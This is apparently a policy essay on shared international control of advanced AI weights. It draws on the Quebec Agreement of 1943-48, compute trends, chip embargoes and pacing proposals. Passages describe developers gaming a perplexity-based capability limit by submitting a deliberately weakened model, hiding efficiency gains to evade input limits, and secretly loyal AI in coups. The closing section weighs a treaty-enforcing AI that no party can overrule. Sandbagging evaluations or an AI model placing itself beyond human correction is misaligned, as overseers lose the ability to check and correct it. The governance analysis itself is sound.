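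Hardware is getting cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.9 a year. Long and colleagues put the cost of training large models at hundreds of millions of dollars. On these trends, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $33 million in two years and a little over $500,000 in five.

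The US could afford the full price from the start, so money would not hold it back. The falling price matters mainly because a cheaper run needs fewer chips and is easier to hide.

### Aiming at a moving target

The founders would presumably keep improving the shared model, and the newest version would always be expensive to match. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued until 2030, developers could train with roughly 3,000 times as much computing power as in early 2026.

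Larger training runs and better efficiency both make an old model easier to replace. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, matching today's model will take one-fifteenth of the compute of a leading run next year and 1/225 the year after. At that point it hardly matters whether the founders split the layers or the secret. If they locked the model away and never updated it, a veto over it would soon not restrain anyone with a large data centre.

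Suppose the US keeps a tenth of the project's computing power outside the project, expands it at the same rate and knows all the project's methods. If it defected, it could match the current shared model once its computing power had grown, and the amount needed to train such a model had fallen, by a combined factor of ten. At a combined rate of fifteenfold a year, that would take about ten months, so the US would trail the newest shared model by less than a year.

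Competition between companies gives some evidence that such lags are realistic. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, scored within about 0.2 points of each other on a scale where the best score rises 0.55 points a year. That spread equals four or five months of progress, among developers who don't share their weights. Open models trailed by a similar 4 to 7 months in AISI's hacking tests, although those tests covered only one skill. Anthropic's models did better at programming than their overall score predicted and worse at a test involving images, so two models with the same overall score might still differ in the one ability that a defector needs.

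These companies are also large and well funded, and they learn from published research and each other's former employees. A government training a model in secret would lose some of that help. But the US would have the project's training recipe, because US staff would have run the original training. It would not need to repeat the failed experiments, which are not counted in the cost of a final training run.

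AI could shorten the lag further by speeding up research into better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that these come largely from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. If research went twice as fast, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and the cost of training from scratch after two years would be C/81 instead of C/9.

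Doubling the speed of research is harder than it sounds, though. A developer might report that AI does 80% of its research, but if people take as long as before on the other 20%, the work can go at most five times as fast, even if the AI's part takes no time. The gain is smaller still if people spend half their time checking what the AI produced, and experiments have to wait for chips whether people or AI design them. The figures developers publish about themselves are hard for outsiders to check and serve as advertising. Co-keyholders would learn more from tracking how quickly the cost of a fixed capability falls.

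### Chips, energy, data and staff

MacAskill's treaty would limit training outside the project to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP). A run of that size is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a typical training run, so about 290,000 of them would need a hundred days to reach the limit. Including cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

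If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability soon needs much less:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 97,000 | 135 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |

Newer chips would reduce the numbers further. If this trend continued for five years, the run would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors have to watch more sites as the run gets smaller, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either start broad or keep expanding.

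Data would probably hold the US back less than chips would. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 TB, which fits on a few hard drives, and the US could copy them while running the project. The records and practice environments for reinforcement learning may be harder to reuse elsewhere, but American staff would have built many of them.

Those staff might be the harder resource to divert. If a few hundred specialists left the project together, their foreign colleagues would notice, and any of the specialists could reveal the plan. An AI that did most of the research would weaken this constraint too, because a small team could then do the work. The project's own model could help that team unless the founders monitored what it was doing.

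The co-keyholders' strongest protection is therefore probably a verified ban on outside training, enforced by inspectors or by the chips themselves. The ban has to cover American chips both inside and outside the project. Some of the eight could also withhold the equipment and parts they supply to the chip industry, but this would only slow the growth of the American stock, because the chips already installed would keep working.

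The limit would also have to fall as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the founders would have to cut the limit from 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations in two years and to 4.1 × 10^24 in five to keep the permitted capability constant. MacAskill lets the project adjust the limit, but with 52% of the votes the US could block any reduction. A treaty could avoid this by lowering the limit automatically unless the founders vote to keep it. But the falling limit would eventually bring ordinary companies and universities under the ban, and they would need the project's approval for work that nobody worries about today.

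Even an automatic rule works only if the parties know how efficient the best methods are. If the US discovered a tenfold improvement and kept it secret, it could train a model that its partners thought required 10^28 operations while staying under a limit of 10^27. The inspectors would find the permitted number of chips doing the permitted amount of work. The leading party is the most likely to make such a discovery, and its co-keyholders might not learn of it until they saw what the new model could do.

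## The Quebec Agreement, 1943 to 1948: a veto lost to a stronger partner

A limit on outside training, like every other rule in the treaty, restrains the US only while the US complies. Britain once had a veto over a much more capable American project. In August 1943 the two countries secretly agreed that neither would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent once, in July 1945. By January 1948 Britain had given up the veto by agreement.

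### How Britain got a veto

Britain started ahead of the United States. In 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and might take as little as two years to build. That October President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill didn't reply until December, and the programmes stayed separate. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little or nothing to bring to a merger.

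The American project was soon so far ahead that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, estimated that the United States was doing ninety percent of the work. He saw little reason to share more than necessary. In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to restrict what Britain received. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything.

British officials estimated what they would need to continue alone. A plant to separate uranium might cost £50 million, a reactor in Canada could take five years, and the programme would need about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel in the middle of a war. They unanimously advised approaching the Americans again first.

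Roosevelt restored the exchange in July 1943, and he and Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) shows that each country promised never to use the weapon against the other, and not to use it against third parties or give them information about it without the other's consent. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. The two sides would share scientific research fully, but sharing information about building and running large plants would need special arrangements, which let the American managers withhold a good deal.

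Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, wrote that the idea of an independent British deterrent was already well entrenched by then. Britain may therefore always have cared less about the veto than about learning enough to build its own bomb.

The Quebec Agreement was a two-of-two rule with no technical enforcement. The bomb would work without British consent, so Britain's veto depended entirely on an American promise.

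### Consent in July 1945

On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic test, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's consent to using the bomb against Japan. The Combined Policy Committee recorded it as a joint decision.

This was the only time anyone used the procedure, and it doesn't show whether a British refusal would have stopped the US. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". Their note is in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944); "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.

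At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". When Wilson mentioned this in June 1945, the Americans couldn't find their copy. Somebody had filed it among a naval aide's papers, apparently thinking "tube alloys" referred to naval guns or boilers. Britain sent a photocopy, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, doubted that it was genuine. Roosevelt had died in April, and Churchill lost office in July.

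### How cooperation ended

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Groves and Anderson drafted a longer paper that would have replaced the duty to obtain consent with a duty only to consult. According to minutes published by the U.S. State Department, Robert Patterson, the new Secretary of War, called this paper preliminary because there had been no time to write a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement.

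Negotiators never finished the replacement for the Quebec Agreement. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history, explains that the Americans worried about the United Nations Charter, which requires governments to register new treaties. Registration would have made the three-country deal public, which could have upset the UN talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced that it would build large plutonium reactors, and the Americans were reluctant to help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

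The committee gave up in April 1946 and left the matter to the governments. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had voluntarily stopped its own work during the war and was now entitled to help. He complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium, which benefited them, but much less on sharing information, which would benefit Britain. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" meant basic science, and that nobody had told him he was promising to help build a plutonium plant.

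Congress then wrote the restriction into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which ended the sharing of technical information with every foreign country, including Britain. Truman signed it on 1 August, and it took effect at the start of 1947. Members of Congress knew nothing of either wartime agreement when they passed the act. British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier, and in January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb.

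The veto formally outlasted all this. American officials could end the exchange of information simply by no longer providing it. The consent clause only required them not to act without consent, and it stayed in force for 21 months after the talks failed because nobody could agree on a replacement. A founder of the nine-country project might find a similar difference between the key share in its own safe and its right to be briefed by American staff, since the US could end the briefings at any time without asking anyone.

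### Uranium and the end of the veto

Britain still had uranium the US needed. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain had little use for its half yet, so its stockpile grew to more than 3,000 tons while the American programme ran short.

The congressional committee on atomic energy first heard about the Quebec Agreement on 12 May 1947, in an oral summary, and its members were furious that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons. *Memorandum of Conversation*, by Secretary of Defense Forrestal, describes a meeting that November with two senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told them that he wanted to scrap the clause that gave Britain the veto and move most of the British uranium to North America. Vandenberg was satisfied with the plan but said that if it failed, he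 would have to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain. Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe.

Lovett didn't want to trade aid for uranium. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he argues that no British government could be expected to surrender such an important asset for dollars that would barely ease its financial crisis. His colleagues agreed to keep the two subjects apart. But they knew that Congress might link them if the talks failed, and the British probably had some idea of this. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947), Lovett told the British in December that he had brought the talks forward to keep the issue out of the debate on European aid.

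According to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), the British negotiators arrived with orders not to give up a single pound of their uranium stockpile. They went home partway through the talks and came back ready to agree. Lovett attributed the change to a frank explanation that no Western country would be safe if a lack of uranium held back American bomb production. He was addressing the congressional committee that had demanded this result, so he may have understated the part played by the threat to aid. He also said the Canadians, who were also at the talks, had privately supported the American case in London.

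On 7 January 1948 the three countries recorded new terms, called the modus vivendi, in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. These informal terms replaced the Quebec Agreement and dropped its consent clause. The US got all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, and Britain could keep little more uranium than its current work required. In exchange, the US agreed to share information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Lovett told the committee, "We stand to learn more than we give." Arneson later acknowledged that the US had shared less than Britain would have liked.

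When Britain lost its veto, the US badly needed Britain's uranium, and Britain used that advantage to get information and goodwill instead of keeping the veto. This was probably a reasonable choice, because Britain couldn't enforce the veto but could use the information in its own weapons programme. Keyholders in an AI project might similarly accept medicines or computing power they can use at once in exchange for a formal right they doubt they could enforce.

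### Did the American lead decide the terms?

The simplest explanation is that each agreement reflected what the two countries could do at the time. The US offered a joint project when Britain was ahead, stopped sharing when it thought it no longer needed help, and let Britain back in as a junior partner in 1943 partly because a few British scientists were still useful. This explains the end of the veto less well, because the veto lasted nearly two and a half years after August 1945, when the US had working bombs and Britain had none. The shortage of ore and the anger in Congress explain the date better.

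American law explains why the exchange stayed so narrow, and Arneson calls the McMahon Act the inhibiting factor. But Truman had refused to help with the plutonium plant in April 1946, more than three months before he signed the Act. The Act also dealt with information, and the consent clause stayed in force for another 17 months.

Spying made it harder for American officials to defend cooperation. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector in Canada, exposed the physicist Alan Nunn May as a spy. May had worked in the joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the bomb itself, was a more damaging spy, but his spying came to light only in 1950, so it can't explain the loss of the veto. Despite the secrecy around the Quebec Agreement, a Soviet agent reported its terms to Moscow about two weeks after it was signed, more than three years before the congressional committee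 heard of it. Donald Maclean, who signed the minutes of the December 1947 talks as one of the joint secretaries, was also a Soviet agent.

Personal ties mattered in 1943, when Roosevelt overrode advisers who wanted to keep Britain out. But they were a weak basis for a lasting arrangement, because leaders die or lose elections, and because Roosevelt himself had agreed to restrict the exchange in 1942.

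Because of the American lead, the US probably had little to lose by doing without British consent, while Congress, the ore shortage and the change of leaders determined when it did so. Historians can't cleanly separate these causes with only one case.

Later events give the capability explanation some further support. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, much as a partner in a shared AI might train its own replacement model. The test did not restore close cooperation, and a month later the US tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957 and a more powerful one the following April. In July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, and Congress amended the McMahon Act to allow it. However, the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in October 1957, which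 gave the Americans a separate reason to work with an ally. The 1958 agreement also did not restore the British veto.

### The commitment problem

Anderson's "dwindling asset" is what political scientists call a commitment problem. James Fearon set out the logic in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight even though both would gain from a settlement, and Robert Powell extended it in 2006. A party that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise to keep treating its partners as equals, because it will be able to demand better terms later. Its partners know this and may prefer a contest while they still have a chance of winning.

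Suppose the leading party and its partners must divide the benefits of two periods. The first is worth 1 and the second, after AI has become far more powerful, is worth 10. If they fight over control now, the leader has a 50% chance of winning the benefits of both periods. If they wait until the second period, the leader's chance is 95%. Win or lose, each side gives up 10% of whatever is at stake when they fight. The fight could be a war, a trade embargo or a race to build a rival project.

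In the second period, the leader can expect 95% of the benefits from a contest, minus the 10% it would lose by fighting. It will therefore accept no less than 85%, which leaves its partners at most 1.5 of that period's 10 units. If the partners wait, they get at most 2.5 of the 11 units across both periods, even if the leader lets them have everything in the first. A contest now gives them 4.4, which is half of the 11 units minus the 1.1 they would lose by fighting.

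| What the partners do | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | At most 1 | At most 1.5 | At most 2.5 |
| Start a contest now | 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Split everything equally, if the deal lasts | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Both sides would prefer the equal split to a contest now, since the leader would also expect only 4.4 from fighting. But once the second period begins, the leader can get 8.5 from a contest and only 5 under the deal. Its partners have no reason to believe it will keep its word, so they may fight over control at once and waste 2.2 between them.

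The result depends on the numbers. The partners could do at least as well by waiting if the second period were worth less than 2.4 times the first and the leader gave them all of the first. They would also have no reason to fight if their chance of winning now were below about 33%. Britain's chance was probably well below that in 1943, when its officials thought they couldn't build a bomb in time for the war. On this reading, signing was sensible, and Britain had lost its best chance to bargain in 1941. It still led then, but Churchill took two months to answer a letter.

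### What can hold a stronger party to an agreement

Agreements do sometimes last after one side has become much stronger, and one reason is that the partners may have something the leader still needs. In the example, the partners need at least 34% of the second period's benefits to do as well by waiting as by fighting now, again assuming that they get all of the first period's. The leader will accept the remaining 66% only if the harm it would suffer from a contest equals 29% of the second period's benefits instead of 10%. The partners' hold over the leader therefore has to add 19 percentage points to that harm.

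Voters, courts or a legislature can also deter a government from breaking its promise if they would punish it for doing so. But the Quebec Agreement was kept secret from all but a small circle, so no American politician would have lost votes by abandoning it. When Congress did find out, keeping the promise became politically riskier than breaking it. Britain couldn't appeal to public opinion either, because Truman refused Churchill's request in 1951 to publish the text. Churchill read it to Parliament in April 1954, and the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists its publication as an official paper that year.

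The nine founders could avoid that mistake by ratifying their treaty in public. American law could also make it a crime to decrypt the weights without six consents, so that officials who ignored the treaty would risk prosecution. Congress could repeal such a law, but only openly, which would give the other founders some warning.

Revisable terms may also prevent an open break, although they help the weaker side less. Once the leader is at 95%, its partners can expect to gain only 5% from a contest and lose 10% by fighting it, so they would accept almost any revision. The 1948 agreement was a revision of this kind, made by consent and in a friendly atmosphere, and it removed the veto.

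The timing of the revision therefore matters. The permanent arrangements in MacAskill's draft treaty may not be due until years after AGI, when the other founders' bargaining power may be at its lowest. Those founders would do better to settle now which rules will stay in force if later talks fail. The British veto survived from 1946 to 1948 because the old agreement continued by default.

### Chip-making equipment in the nine-country project

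The closest thing to uranium in the nine-country project is the equipment for making advanced chips. In the note published by Forethought, MacAskill says other countries could try to get the US to join by threatening to withhold AI chips or the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, or to supply China instead. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the US would still control most of what the project does. That may be true when the US is deciding whether to join. If it later had a decisive lead and could escape its partners' vetoes, the threats would have to outweigh a much stronger temptation.

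The four founders chosen for their place in the chip industry are just enough to block decryption under the six-of-nine rule. If the other founders consent, the US would need to win over only one of the four. Canada's quiet help in 1947 suggests that the closest allies of the US might help persuade that founder.

How much an embargo would hurt depends on how fast events move. Suppose the American stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, and an embargo stopped all new supplies. The US would have only 16% less computing power than it otherwise would have had after three months, but 50% less after one year and 75% less after two. An embargo could therefore be a serious threat in a slow transition and nearly useless in an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months.

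Withholding only new machines would work even more slowly, because factories could keep making chips with the machines they already had. Refusing spare parts and repairs would probably take effect sooner. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. The US might therefore keep buying Taiwanese chips for some time after the Netherlands stopped shipping machines.

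Some of the incentives MacAskill suggests would weaken the threat. The partners could put the US first in line for the best chips, guarantee it a certain number, and help persuade ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to expand production. These offers might be necessary to bring the US in. But each shipment would make the next one less important, and the US would be free to use its AI to develop substitutes. American officials thought about uranium in the same way. Lovett said the US needed more imported ore at least until new techniques reduced its dependence.

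In 1948 the US insisted that Britain hold no idle stockpile, and the founders could borrow that condition. They could supply chips and equipment only as fast as the joint project used them, and count the chips that American companies hold outside the project. The US would probably object, as Britain did. It could also retaliate by withholding American parts and software that the supply chain depends on.

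### Where the comparison with the atomic bomb fails

The founders would have a physical safeguard that Britain lacked. A line in a committee's minutes was enough to end the British veto. Even if the treaty were changed, the US would still have to obtain the missing key share, for example from a safe in Tokyo, or persuade the government that held it to hand it over. However, anyone who decrypts the weights can copy them, whereas each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium.

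The United States also could not have hidden the use of an atomic bomb from Britain. But a government could copy an AI model's weights or run them for a forbidden purpose without its partners noticing, so it might never face the political consequences of a breach.

Britain and the US shared an enemy, Germany, when they signed the Quebec Agreement and a rival, the Soviet Union, when they replaced it, so each had reasons to want the other strong. A country with a decisive lead in AI might not need allies against any rival, and its partners would then have less to offer than Britain did in 1948.

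The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how much a late start matters. Britain tested its first bomb seven years after the US and still became a nuclear power, because even a less advanced bomb can destroy a city. An AI model seven years behind the leader's might give its owner very little protection. If AI also speeds up its own development, a founder that gives up its veto may not get the ten years Britain had to become worth dealing with again.

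## Proposals to share, limit or bind the lead

Britain had a veto over the use of the American bomb for more than four years, but no say in how far ahead the American project got. The nine founders could try to deal with the lead itself by sharing the leading member's best AI with the others, limiting how capable anyone's AI may become, or building an AI that enforces the treaty against all of them, including the strongest.

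### Sharing the leading party's AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a state. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. With advanced AI, leaders could replace those people with systems that obey only the leaders, or build systems that are secretly loyal to them. They could also keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.

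A leading keyholder would have exclusive access to the best AI. To keep any small group from having such access, Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that developers tell those parties what the models can do, how the models should behave and how the company is using its computing power.

Sharing the US model would help the co-keyholders wherever a US lead hurts them. They could use it to inspect a proposed update, check the claims in a request to decrypt, and find flaws in the approval software that their own weaker model misses.

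Even with equal models, the US would have an advantage over its partners because it could run far more copies. Suppose finding a certain flaw takes one copy a million hours on average. With 100,000 copies, the US would need about ten hours. A partner with 2,000 copies would need 500 hours, or about three weeks. But the partner decides when to install new software. If it searches the software for a month before installing it, it will probably find the flaw before the US can use it.

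Sharing a model is risky because a thief who gets a copy can use it to find flaws, just as a defender can. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance a year of losing its copy, the chance that at least one would lose it in a given year would be about 17%. OpenAI considers power badly balanced both when any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people and when one company or a few companies control the economy.

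However, eight governments are a much smaller group than the public, and a government can use a model without having its weights. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was partial sharing of this kind. The company gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to defenders it chose, and kept the weights.

Access on those terms can end suddenly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with the June 2026 export controls that Miotti described. The controls restricted foreigners, but the suspension cut off Americans too, perhaps because the company couldn't reliably tell them apart. Losing its best defensive tool for several weeks would leave a government exposed for a long time, given that GPT-6 Astra typically took over AISI's hardest simulated network in less than two days.

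The founders could guard against this by giving each member its own copy of a recent model, to run on its own machines. Suppose the treaty required the US to hand over every model within six months of finishing it. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, US models could never handle tasks more than about 2.4 times as long as the other members' models could. A threshold can't protect a model that all nine governments hold in full, so this suits only models they would trust each other to have, and the newest model could stay locked.

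The leading party's reason to agree is less clear. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to want strong safeguards while they don't know who will end up in control. That argument is weak for the nine countries, which all know that the US would probably lead. It may be stronger inside the US, where a senator can't be sure which president, agency or company will control the best model in 2032, and may prefer that somebody in Tokyo or The Hague has one nearly as good.

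Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that some safeguards take more than one person to remove, and that leaders may never consider a takeover if no clear opportunity appears. A copy of the weights on Dutch machines would be one of the harder safeguards to remove.

### What OpenAI and Amodei would limit

The founders could also slow the leading party down. On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for limits on AI development. Neither was writing about shared control, so their proposals are relevant here only if the limits would also keep keyholders closer together.

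*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposes them because people might struggle to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its designers had built it to follow their intentions. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

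OpenAI suggests measuring models partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better.

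Perplexity is easy to measure, but a developer near a limit has a reason to score badly. It could keep its real model and submit a version that follows that model 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the whole vocabulary. The probability of the right word would drop from 12.5% to about 10%, and the perplexity would rise from 8 to about 10. Perplexity can also miss what later training adds, such as the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which should catch some of these problems.

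Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set out a broader plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

- Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

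*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists what the companies might limit under the second step: the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns this into principles for a law. Two would limit progress directly, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An expert government agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power but doesn't say where the thresholds should be set.

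Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls these two kinds of rule speed limits and safety gates, and adds a third kind, input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power. MacAskill's cap of 10^27 operations is an input limit. Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. A party that hid a more efficient training method would be gaming such a limit. He thinks lasting control over the pace needs all three kinds of rule in sequence.

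### Whether a limit narrows the gap

Slowing everyone down doesn't by itself narrow the gap in capability between them. Suppose the leader is at level 30 on some scale of capability, its partner is at level 15, and each gains 10 levels a year.

| Rule | Gap now | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Both slowed to 5 levels a year | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the leading party slowed to 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
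| Ceiling at level 40 for everyone | 15 | 15 | 0 |

If both parties slow down equally, the partner takes three years instead of eighteen months to reach the leading party's present level. The partner remains just as outmatched, and for longer. In this example, a ceiling closes the gap only after two and a half years, and it makes no difference during the first year.

OpenAI's proposal would set a limit that holds developers back until it is raised. If each developer may pass the limit as soon as its own safeguards are good enough, the best-funded developer will probably pass first and the gap will reopen. To prevent this, the founders could raise the limit only when several members are ready to use the higher one.

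A ceiling also raises the reward for cheating. If everyone else has stopped at 40, a party that secretly reaches 55 regains its 15-level lead, and its partners may not know they need to catch up.

Amodei's waiting period is the same length for everyone, but it can narrow a gap because it slows the fastest developer the most. Suppose the leading party needs only 30 days to develop each new model because AI does so much of its research, while its partner needs 180.

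| Waiting period | Leading party's models per year | Partner's models per year | Extra models the leader gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 14 days | 8.3 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 60 days | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

With a 90-day wait, no developer could produce more than about four such models a year, however fast its AI worked. This is probably the most useful limit proposed so far for keyholders, since it would slow developers most in an intelligence explosion and very little in ordinary times. The table exaggerates the effect because it assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait, but a company could continue that work using its previous model. A company might also improve its models in many small steps and argue that none of them was "much more capable" than the last.

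Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

His proposed law would cover only the leading companies, so a founder that was well behind could keep going at full speed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues the opposite, that heavy regulation would crush newcomers and protect companies like Anthropic. Both could be true at different times, because a Japanese or German project might catch up freely for years and then, near the frontier, face rules that the established companies had helped to write.

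Amodei writes, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". He thinks the lead gives them time to slow down safely. The other eight founders are all democracies, so they aren't the target. But Miotti describes the June restrictions as applying to foreign nationals in general, so a government that regards its lead as a security asset may not exempt friendly countries.

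Some politicians think that slowing down isn't enough. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If every country had such a ban and kept to it, no keyholder could pull very far ahead. But co-keyholders who rely on an American law would have no say if Congress repealed it.

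### Who would check the limit

Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their promises. Six researchers from METR have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October (Punto Informatico). Someone inside the company could notice a weakened test model or an undeclared training run much more easily than someone who only receives reports.

Evaluators may have less access than this suggests. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the arrangement but writes that the companies are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A leading keyholder would have the same excuse for limiting access, and a stronger one if its secrets were also military.

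Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. Part 2 would partly meet this objection by letting regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators would get this power only if Congress passed a law and the president did not veto it.

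Until then, the companies may not be able to make a binding agreement among themselves. Holland & Knight explain that American courts could treat a pact to slow development as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is illegal regardless of motive if the pact has no other purpose. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would be safer legally but wouldn't limit development. OpenAI has a practical reason to want common rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and says the pause hurt it competitively (Anews).

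A treaty between governments would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but the other eight founders would then be worried about the American government. An American agency can restrain an American company, but it is unlikely to restrain its own government. The other founders would need their own evaluators inside American laboratories, with authority that doesn't come from Washington. OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder, and such a body could send these evaluators.

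Leicht warns that if AI systems build their successors quickly enough, even evaluators inside the company may be unable to tell whether the work is safe. A limit therefore has to take effect while people, or the AI they trust, still understand what they are checking.

### Binding the leader with a treaty AI

Sharing or limiting the lead depends on the leading party's continued cooperation, so both approaches have the commitment problem that Britain faced. In principle, the founders could avoid this problem by building an AI that enforces their agreement and that none of them can overrule.

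*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the case that this could work for an extremely long time. The paper argues that advanced AI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue its original aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. An institution can store its aims digitally, with almost no errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each check, and the institution corrects mistakes by majority vote. With nine copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about one in eight trillion. With fifteen, it is less than one in 10^20.
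2. Written rules never cover everything, so somebody has to interpret them. An advanced AI could do this much as the authors would have. It might even consult detailed simulations of their minds.
3. Human institutions drift because their members die, compete for power and teach their successors slightly different values. AI systems needn't age, and the institution could compare each one with the stored original and replace any that had changed.
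4. Outsiders could still destroy the institution. But if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it when it began, it could stay ahead of any challenger, and copies in many places would protect it from disasters.

The paper argues that this would be possible but does not recommend it. The argument assumes that people can build an AI that reliably pursues the aims they give it.

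The treaty AI appeals to keyholders because it could let the leading party make a promise today that it could not break later. The AI might control the project's data centres, refuse to run any model without six consents, and watch for secret training. Such a binding promise would also remove the weaker parties' reason to start a fight while they still had a chance of winning.

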